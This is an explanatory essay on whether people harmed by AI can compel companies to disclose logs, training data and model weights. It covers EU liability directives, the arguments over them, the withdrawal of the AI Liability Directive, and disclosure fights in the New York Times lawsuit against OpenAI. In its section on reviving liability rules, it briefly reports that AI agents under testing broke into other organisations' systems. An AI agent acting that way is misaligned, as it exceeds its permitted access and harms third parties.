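# Should people harmed by AI be able to compel disclosure of technical evidence?

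## What evidence AI companies hold and what courts can order

Compelled disclosure is a court order that makes a party hand over evidence. It matters in lawsuits over artificial intelligence because the claimant, the person who sues, usually sees only the result, such as a wrong dose on a screen or a rejection email. The defendant, the company that built or ran the system, holds the records that could explain the result. Since the claimant normally has to prove the case, a justified complaint can fail for lack of evidence. Courts in the United States have wide powers to order disclosure. Most courts in the European Union have narrower powers, which EU institutions have tried to widen through two directives, laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive,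 adopted in 2024, covers defective products, including software and AI, that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

### What each kind of record can prove

Documentation, meaning a developer's written records of design, testing, known risks and incidents, is the best evidence of what a company knew. If a test report from March shows that a dosing app misplaces decimal points, and the company released the app in April, an injured patient has most of a negligence case. But documentation describes the system in general, so it cannot establish what the app recommended to a particular patient on a given evening. The defendant's own employees also write it, and it won't show a risk that none of them recorded.

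To establish what happened that evening, the patient needs logs, the stored records of what a system was given and what it produced. A log can show whether she typed 7 kilograms or 70 and what dose the system returned. It will not show why the model produced that dose or whether a careful developer would have prevented it. To learn how often the error occurs, she needs other users' logs, which are full of private information. A company may also have deleted its logs or never kept any.

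Training data is the text, images or other material from which a model learned. If a hiring system learned from ten years of recruiters' decisions, and the recruiters rarely chose anyone over fifty, the data supports a claim that the model learned the same preference. Proving that claim requires testing the finished model, because a model learns from a huge number of examples and an expert reading them can seldom trace an output to particular ones.

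A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A judge couldn't find a defect by reading them, but whoever has them can run the model. An expert can resubmit a rejected application with only the age changed and compare the scores, which is one of the most direct tests for bias. The results may differ from what the applicant experienced, because the product also included instructions, filters and databases around the model, and the company may since have replaced the version that assessed her. Many models also choose their output partly at random, so an expert can rerun one to measure how often an error happens, but not to establish what it did on a particular day. Companies guard weights closely because anyone who has them can copy the model, but an expert with supervised access to the right version can run many of the same tests without holding a copy.

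The records a claimant needs depend on the legal basis of the claim. In a fault-based claim, she must show that the defendant acted carelessly, and most of the evidence for that comes from documentation. In a product liability claim, she must instead show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, so logs and tests matter more.

### Discovery in the US, document orders in Europe

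American claimants obtain these records through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence on request. The claimant first needs a complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets her request any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the stakes, the cost of producing the material against its likely benefit, and each side's access to the information. The last factor favours people who sue AI companies, since they have almost no access. The rule exempts no kind of record, so a claimant may request a model's weights as well as emails, but the parties will argue over whether she needs the weights enough to justify producing them.

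A company cannot defeat such a request merely by showing that the evidence contains a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. The company can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A typical order lets only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. For source code, judges often approve inspection in a room with an offline computer, and the experts may not take a copy with them. If a party defies a discovery order, the judge may make it pay costs, treat the disputed facts as proved or enter judgment against it. The rules are more lenient when a party loses electronic records. The judge may tell a jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

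In most EU courts, each side brings the evidence it already has. A judge may order the opponent to produce a particular document that the claimant can identify, but the claimant has no general right to search the other side's files. (Ireland, a common-law country, is an exception.) This works poorly in AI cases because a claimant cannot identify a test report she does not know exists. The law firm survey in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives Belgium as an example. The Belgian government has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes beyond the country's Judicial Code.

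### The AI Liability Directive proposal

The withdrawn proposal, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022), dealt with fault-based claims. The European Parliament's summary describes these as claims under rules that make people pay for damage they cause intentionally or by a negligent act or omission. The proposal would have changed how a claimant gets evidence (Article 3) and what she has to prove (Article 4), without creating a new right to compensation.

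Article 3 would have let a person ask a court for disclosure before suing, which was its most unusual feature. This "potential claimant" first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, then give the court enough facts and evidence to support the plausibility of a claim. A claimant who had already sued could also ask. The court could order disclosure from the system's provider, anyone who had taken over a provider's duties, or the "user", the proposal's term for an organisation running the system. If someone other than the defendant held the evidence, the claimant first had to make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

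All of this applied only to a specific high-risk AI system suspected of causing the damage. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, places stricter duties on high-risk categories of systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose chatbot would usually not have been covered.

Judges had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, weighing everyone's legitimate interests, including the protection of trade secrets and national security. They could take measures to keep a disclosed trade secret confidential, and the company had to have a legal way to challenge the disclosure order. Judges could also order a company to preserve evidence, which matters most for logs that are scheduled for deletion.

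Article 3 did not list what counts as evidence. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, it would have covered training and validation data, technical documentation and the records that the AI Act obliges companies to keep. That fits the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), which presents the right to disclosure as the means of making the AI Act's documentation duties "operational for liability". The articles mention training data sets only in Article 4 and never mention weights, so an order to disclose weights would have had to rest on the general test of necessity and proportionality.

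If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. This presumption was rebuttable, meaning that the court would treat the breach as proved unless the defendant disproved it. It applied only to defendants in damages claims, so it would not have covered third parties or a company that defied an order obtained by a *potential* claimant.

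Presumed carelessness still leaves the question of whether the carelessness did any harm. The chain has two links: the fault must have influenced the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. Article 4 would have let courts presume the first link under three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it after a refusal to disclose. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
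- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output or the system's failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault: poor-quality training data, lack of transparency, design that prevents human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to take corrective action immediately. Missing logs are not on the list. The provision containing the list requires the claimant to have "demonstrated" the breach, but the general condition accepts a presumed one. Article 3 refers to the list when it sets out the presumption, so the Commission probably meant a presumed breach to be enough. An organisation that used a high-risk system was at fault if it ignored the instructions for use, failed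 to monitor or suspend the system as required, or gave it irrelevant input data.

Exceptions limited how much this helped claimants. For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. It applied to someone using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. Any defendant could rebut the presumption.

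The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024) reports that most of the concerns member states raised about Article 4 were about its complexity and unclear concepts. The Presidency suggested deleting the article's list of breaches and its distinction between high-risk and other systems. It also asked member states whether they still wanted disclosure before a lawsuit, which would help a victim who might otherwise have to sue several companies to find the responsible one.

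### The Product Liability Directive

Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can obtain evidence only after bringing a claim, and only from the defendant. If she presents facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of her claim, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. She does not have to show that the defendant already refused to provide it. The article covers every kind of AI product, whether or not it is high-risk.

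The limits resemble those of the failed proposal. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the interests of both parties and of third parties, especially in confidential information and trade secrets. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list the minimum measures for protecting a secret: restricting access to documents and hearings, and handing over redacted versions.

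A court may also require a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This power could matter more than any other part of Article 9, because a company could otherwise disclose everything as forty million lines of raw logs that the claimant may not be able to understand. According to the recitals, the evidence that can be disclosed includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds.

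A defendant that shows it needs evidence to counter the claim can also make the claimant disclose hers, which for an injured patient might mean medical records or the contents of her phone. Neither the articles nor the recitals mention model weights. "Relevant evidence" is broad enough to include them, but a claimant would have to persuade the judge that supervised tests would not be enough.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant and then lightens it through presumptions, all of them rebuttable.

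| Provision | What triggers it | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The claimant shows a breach of a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered | Defect |
| 10(2)(c) | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, in reasonably foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
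| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Only the last row was written with AI in mind. The European Union's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Their example of a complex causal link is one that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to prove that establishing the link is difficult, or explain how the system's characteristics make it difficult.

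### A patient and a job applicant

Suppose a patient follows a dosing app that recommends ten times the right dose, and she ends up in intensive care. The maker has logs of the session but withholds them. The directive counts personal injury as damage and the app as a product, whether it runs on her phone or in the cloud. A screenshot and a hospital report would make her claim plausible, and a court would very likely find disclosure of her session logs necessary and proportionate. If the maker still refuses, the court presumes under Article 10(2)(a) that the app was defective.

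Poisoning by overdose is the kind of damage one expects from an app that recommends overdoses, so Article 10(3) should create a presumption of causation. But that paragraph applies once it "has been established" that the product is defective, and the directive does not specify whether an unrebutted presumption of defectiveness is enough. Courts will probably accept that it is, since the penalty for refusing to disclose evidence would otherwise be much weaker. If they do not, she can use medical evidence to prove causation.

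She might not need to rely on the maker's refusal. Article 10(2)(c) would give her the same presumption if the overdose resulted from an obvious malfunction, and a tenfold overdose looks like one. The maker would probably reply that she entered the wrong weight, but its best evidence for that is the logs it is withholding. Article 10(4) is less useful to her at this stage because it presupposes disclosure. It could help her if the maker handed over everything and her expert still could not find the fault.

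If the logs never existed, the company has none to disclose, so the presumption of a defect for refusing disclosure does not apply. Where EU or national law requires a product to be able to log its operation, the recitals treat lacking that ability as a breach of a safety requirement, and the court presumes a defect on that ground. If no law requires logging, neither presumption applies, and the patient has to rely on the obvious malfunction or on complexity.

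A 56-year-old job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has lost a salary and suffered discrimination, but neither counts as damage under Article 6 of the directive. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A recital adds that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that businesses selling AI agents are liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Article 9 allows disclosure only for claims under the directive, so the applicant cannot use it to obtain evidence either. If the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, she could recover losses resulting from the illness, but not from missing out on the job.

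The AI Liability Directive might have helped her. Recital 2, in EU Monitor's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022), lists non-discrimination among the rights that AI can harm, and hiring systems are high-risk. She could have asked both the employer and the software's developer for records and, if they refused, gone to court before suing. If the developer had later defied a court order in her lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached a duty, such as the duty to train on suitable data. She would still have had to prove that the system's score caused her rejection, which is hard when a recruiter made the final choice from forty candidates.

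For now she can rely on equality law and ordinary national procedure. EU equality rules shift the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, but she lacks those facts. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing AI liability rules back.

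### Which products, and in which countries

The patient can rely on Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive and the presumptions in the table only if the product was placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent of either. The new directive originally covered products from after 9 December 2026, but a recital excluded only those from before that day, so it was unclear whether products launched on 9 December were covered. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

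The cut-off is less clear for AI than for products that stay the same after sale. If an update or a system's own continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly placed on the market at that moment. A dosing app from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major change of model. A change is substantial if product safety rules class it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the hazard.

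Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft.

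The national versions differ on disclosure, although the directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than it is. The survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares two drafts. Denmark's would let courts order a defendant to produce new documents compiled from existing information. Finland's would let courts decide only how a party presents evidence that already exists, and would rule out using fines or bailiffs to enforce such orders. Finland's restriction to existing evidence is hard to reconcile with the directive's recital on newly created documents.

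Finland is more generous to claimants on other points. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), so ordinary difficulties of proof might be enough. Finland also denies makers a defence the directive otherwise allows, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

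If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive itself against a company, because directives do not directly bind private parties. An Austrian patient harmed in January by a newly released app would have to ask the judge to interpret Austria's 1988 Product Liability Act in line with the directive as far as the Act's wording allows, or seek damages from the state for missing the deadline.

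## The arguments for and against compelled disclosure, and why the EU dropped its proposal

The consumer groups that campaigned for AI liability rules were among the harshest critics of the disclosure article the Commission drafted in 2022. They agreed that victims need companies' records, but doubted that most victims would get them or be able to use them.

### Why consumer groups wanted disclosure

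BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, set out its case in *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies* (2022), before the Commission had published either directive. Its main evidence is a 2018 Commission finding that 53% of failed claims under the old product liability rules failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and its link to the damage. The figure covers products of every kind, so the problem predates AI, but BEUC expected AI to make it worse because the systems are complex and opaque and act with some autonomy.

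BEUC also pointed out that makers of digital products keep collecting data about how people use them after the sale. The maker of a dosing app, for example, may have a record of every entry, while a ladder manufacturer has no record of what happened when a rung broke.

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) added an economic argument in its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022). If victims can't prove their claims, a careless supplier never pays for the harm it causes and gains an advantage over careful competitors. Eventually, customers stop trusting any of them. On this view, disclosure benefits people who will never sue, but only if enough victims sue to make carelessness expensive.

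The Commission justified its proposal as a matter of equal treatment. EU Law Analysis (2023) explained that someone harmed by an AI system might get no compensation where someone harmed without AI would, because fault is much harder to prove when AI is involved. If a nurse writes down ten times the right dose, by contrast, the signed chart is evidence of the error and of who made it.

### Why they thought it was not enough

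BEUC never thought disclosure alone would solve the problem. It argued that most consumers lack the skills to interpret technical data and that companies would use trade secrets as a pretext for withholding it, making cases longer and more expensive. BEUC wanted to reverse the burden of proof in every case involving machine learning or automated decisions.

The Product Liability Directive, adopted later, addresses part of this with its rules on understandable evidence and on refusals to disclose. But even with readable logs, the patient will probably still need an expert to determine whether the error came from the model or from what she typed, and she may have to pay that expert long before she knows whether she will win.

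vzbv went through the disclosure article of the AI Liability Directive from the point of view of an ordinary claimant and found one hurdle after another. She first has to know that an AI system was involved, which a job applicant often doesn't, since screening software runs in the background. Then she has to show that the system was high-risk. The AI Act requires a conformity mark on such systems, but for software the mark can sit in the accompanying documentation. She must also ask the company first, which can refuse without consequence, before she can try to convince a court that her claim is plausible.

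That last step could be circular in discrimination cases. vzbv gives the example of software that insurers use to detect fraud from customers' faces, and that reads emotions less accurately in people with dark skin. A customer whose insurance claim is rejected sees only her own rejection. The evidence of discrimination is in the error rates across thousands of customers, which she would be asking the court to order disclosed. A judge could accept published tests of similar software as enough, but the proposal did not specify how plausible a legal claim had to be.

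The proposal also left standards of proof and most rules on causation to national law, and Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that these vary significantly. A claimant with the same test report might therefore have won in one member state and lost in another.

Both consumer groups also objected to the requirement to prove fault. BEUC's deputy head, Ursula Pachl, complained in *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) that consumers would be better protected against a lawnmower that shredded their shoes than against a discriminatory credit score. vzbv proposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and compulsory insurance, both modelled on the rules for car owners. Liability would apply whenever a system, used as intended, caused the kind of damage one would expect from it.

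Under strict liability, claimants would not have to look for evidence of carelessness, but this would not remove the need for disclosure. The 56-year-old job applicant would still have to show that the software lowered her score because of her age, and she would need the model or its test results to do so. The Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability and still contains an article on disclosure.

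BEUC also objected to tying victims' rights to the AI Act's risk categories. Those categories help regulators decide which systems to watch before anything goes wrong, whereas liability applies afterwards, and a victim is no less injured because the system was classed as low-risk. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2024), Belgium raised the related problem that the proposal did not deal with systems the AI Act prohibits. Because the disclosure article covered only high-risk systems, a company running a banned system could have escaped an order that the maker of a legal high-risk system, such as hiring software, would have had to obey.

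### What companies objected to

Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, accepted that claimants have trouble getting evidence and noted that many of those claimants would be businesses. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), it objected mostly to the scope of the disclosure article.

It called the safeguards for trade secrets too vague and asked for a separate article with stricter ones. It also wanted explicit protection for security and access-control mechanisms. The proposal left judges to decide how to keep a secret confidential, whereas the recitals of the Product Liability Directive set minimum measures. Such measures can't undo what an opponent learns from the evidence, which matters most when the opponent is a competitor. vzbv conceded that companies had a better argument for secrecy under the AI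 Liability Directive, because other companies could have used that directive against them. Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive.

Companies also feared requests from people with no real case. BusinessEurope's *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023) warned against "fishing expeditions" and American-style discovery. The proposal defined a "potential claimant" as anyone considering a claim, but Eurochambres wanted to limit disclosure to people with a concrete and clearly identifiable interest.

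The plausibility test deals with much of this, since a person with only a suspicion would have failed it. But Eurochambres was right that the proposal set no deadline after which a company's silence counted as a refusal. A deadline would also have helped claimants, who could otherwise wait months without knowing whether they could go to court.

Eurochambres also suggested that courts should order disclosure only from the defendant, because including other companies risked turning the article into a "bottomless pit". But BEUC and several civil society groups argued in their *Joint letter* (2025) that people usually know they have been harmed without knowing which company in the supply chain is responsible. If the job applicant sues the employer and the software developer turns out to be at fault, she may have to pay the employer's legal costs. The Product Liability Directive nevertheless allows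 disclosure orders only against a defendant.

Ibec, an Irish business group, proposed to define "relevant evidence" as the documentation, information and logs that the AI Act or certain product safety laws already require. Companies would then know in advance what a court could ask for, and would have it ready. But a company writes those records knowing that a regulator may read them. The records might include the March test report on the dosing app but leave out an engineer's email begging the company to postpone the launch.

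The objection about the cost to small firms is harder to answer. In a joint letter about the Product Liability Directive, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents the digital industry, predicted that smaller companies would face immense pressure to settle even claims without merit, which would benefit lawyers and the investors who fund lawsuits. A judge who applies the proportionality test can ask less of a company with ten employees than of Google, but the small company still has to pay lawyers to make that argument, and settling may be cheaper. The AI Liability Directive would also have helped small firms harmed by AI, which was one reason Eurochambres gave for welcoming parts of it.

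BusinessEurope complained that the presumptions would make companies "guilty until proven innocent". This is unfair to the disclosure article, since a company could have avoided its presumption by handing over the evidence. Eurochambres asked, more modestly, for the directive to state that a company could rebut that presumption by proving either that it had complied with the duty or that a breach had not caused the damage.

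BusinessEurope has a stronger objection to the Product Liability Directive's rule for technically complex cases. A developer may disclose everything and still face a presumption of defect because the claimant's expert could not make sense of the system. If the developer's own engineers can't explain the output either, the developer will struggle to prove that nothing was wrong. The claimant must at least show that a defect is likely. Beyond that, the rule reflects a choice about who should bear the uncertainty, and the developer decided to sell a system it could not explain.

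### Whether existing law was sufficient

When the Commission published its proposals, DIGITALEUROPE (2022) said there was too little evidence for new rules on AI and that very few AI lawsuits were under way. The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence against new rules, because lawsuits would also be rare if victims could not find out what had happened to them.

The argument became stronger once the Product Liability Directive covered software. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the second directive "simply not needed" and said nobody had found an example that required it. But the job applicant is such an example, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover her losses.

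BSA, the business software industry's trade association, and other groups pointed to five more EU laws that apply to AI, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation (GDPR). They added that new liability rules could disrupt the contracts that divide liability between businesses. Those contracts don't help the applicant, who never signed one with the developer. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, has pointed out that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating anyone. The GDPR is a partial exception, since it gives people a right to compensation and to information about some automated decisions.

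Industry had not always opposed the AI Liability Directive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), whose members include large American technology companies, at first told the Commission that existing liability law was good enough. When the proposal appeared, it welcomed the AI Liability Directive but criticised the changes to product liability, according to MLex's *Tech companies welcome AI liability rules, criticize product liability for software*. The association later signed the industry call for withdrawal. A likely explanation is that companies preferred a law that required claimants to prove fault to one that did not. BusinessEurope had asked for AI to fall under fault-based rules. Once the EU had adopted strict liability for software anyway, the AI Liability Directive would have done little for companies except expose them to additional claims.

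### How the proposal fell

The EU institutions set the proposal aside while they negotiated the AI Act and resumed work on it in 2024. In September, a study for the Parliament recommended expanding it to cover general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* timeline. National governments, however, were growing more critical. Belgium wrote that the disclosure article "in its present form would be an issue", and by November DIGITALEUROPE was publicly supporting the "many member states" that questioned the whole proposal.

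The Parliament was split as well. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, argued that the directive could bring together 27 national liability laws, but would consider dropping it if it added no value. The directive could not have done as much as Voss claimed, because it set only minimum rules, and vzbv had warned in 2022 that these would leave a patchwork of national laws.

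On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach, as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported.

On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that Europe was regulating the technology too heavily. Some people suspected that the Commission had given in to Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, denied this in a *Financial Times* interview summarised in *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. She said the decision was meant to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, which is not quite the reason given in the work programme. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised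 businesses something similar at the Paris summit, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

The speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission takes longer than a day to write a work programme. American influence could have worked earlier and less visibly. According to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had asked for the withdrawal in January. But European associations wanted the same thing, and governments had been raising doubts since at least the previous autumn. Those doubts and the Commission's deregulation drive are enough to explain the decision, though American pressure may have made it easier.

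"No foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, since real negotiations had never begun. The member states had held only preliminary discussions, and the Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had wanted to continue.

Industry representatives told ITPro that the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork" of AI regulation. The German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, in his *Op-ed*, predicted more fragmentation and accused the Commission of surrendering. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei* reported that the two had written to the Commission asking it to include an updated directive in its next package of digital reforms. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the Commission had misjudged the burden, because liability rules apply only after harm and do not require companies to redesign anything.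 That is true of the rules on proof, but a company that expects disclosure orders will probably spend money on better records, as supporters of the directive would want.

In a joint letter of April 2025, BEUC and its allies called for new rules that included liability without fault, rather than a return to the old text. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, a study the Parliament published in July also concluded that the EU should create a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI, because neither directive dealt with it adequately.

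By then the Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

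### The attempt to revive liability rules

Debate resumed in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. The earlier debate had hardly addressed such cases. An organisation hacked by an agent during a test cannot use the Product Liability Directive, which protects only individuals and applies only to products already on the market, and the company that ran the test holds the logs.

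In a plenary debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

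Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules and that the Socialists and Greens were living on another planet. Her political group was not united, however, and Voss, another member, proposed international inspections of AI along with liability requirements.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal before the Parliament, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He also argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. A week earlier, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen had repeatedly said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

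Most of this argument was about who should pay, and little of it was about how a victim would get the evidence. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara came closer to that question on 10 November, at a seminar described in Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer who believes that chatbots on Character.AI contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. McNamara said that a parent may be able to read what a chatbot told a child, but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress. He wanted the people who made those design choices to explain how they had tested for the risks. Renew Europe, his liberal group, still treated the assessment the Commission had promised in February 2025 as unfinished.

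## US lawsuits over chatbot logs, training data and model weights

American courts have already had to decide many of the questions that stayed hypothetical in Brussels, in most detail in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and related products. Other publishers and authors sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan has combined 16 of the lawsuits. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The publishers want the training data to show what OpenAI copied, and the chat logs to show how often ChatGPT repeats it.

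### Inspecting training data on OpenAI's machines

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents about its use of Times articles in training and for a complete list of the training data. OpenAI offered to let the Times inspect the data instead. That September OpenAI's lawyers told Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles the discovery disputes, that the company had no tools for searching the data efficiently. OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers' experts could run their own searches, and Wang agreed.

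The arrangement protects the company well, since nobody leaves with a copy of the data, but it moves much of the work to the claimant. A later motion by the Times and its fellow publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describes nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. According to the motion, OpenAI also refused to install some of the software the publishers had supplied, and their lawyers and experts had to keep flying across the country.

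In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

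By either account, the training data survived and the experts had to redo work. An expert who works on an opponent's machine depends on the opponent's engineers, even if everyone acts in good faith. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI routinely deletes some of its logs, so the publishers first had to stop the deletions. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Infringement can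 explain only a small share of deletions, and the order affected many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it.

By then OpenAI and the publishers were arguing about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI, which had tens of billions of conversations, offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

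In October OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. This would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers could not have checked what the search missed. For example, a keyword search might not have found a conversation in which ChatGPT paraphrased an investigation without reusing its distinctive phrases.

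On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations that reproduce none of the plaintiffs' work are relevant to fair use, which depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the originals. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that a broad range of logs could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the articles. The logs could equally help OpenAI if they show that most people use ChatGPT for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes or working on spreadsheets.

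She called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the safeguards were enough: a sample far smaller than the full collection, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order already in force. OpenAI objected that removing those details was technically complicated and would take until the end of November. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

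In its appeal brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the requirement of proportionality. Both Wang and the Times relied on the example of a competitor, Anthropic, which had produced five million user conversations, whether or not they were relevant, in a suit brought by Concord and other music publishers. OpenAI had earlier cited the same suit, but in a November letter OpenAI (2025) replied that it had done so only in arguing about the size of the sample. OpenAI was right that Anthropic's decision could not bind it, but the example made it harder to argue that no company could reasonably produce chats in bulk.

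Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he also reasoned that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He said the securities case OpenAI relied on was different because it involved secretly recorded phone calls, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, and nobody disputed that the company held them lawfully.

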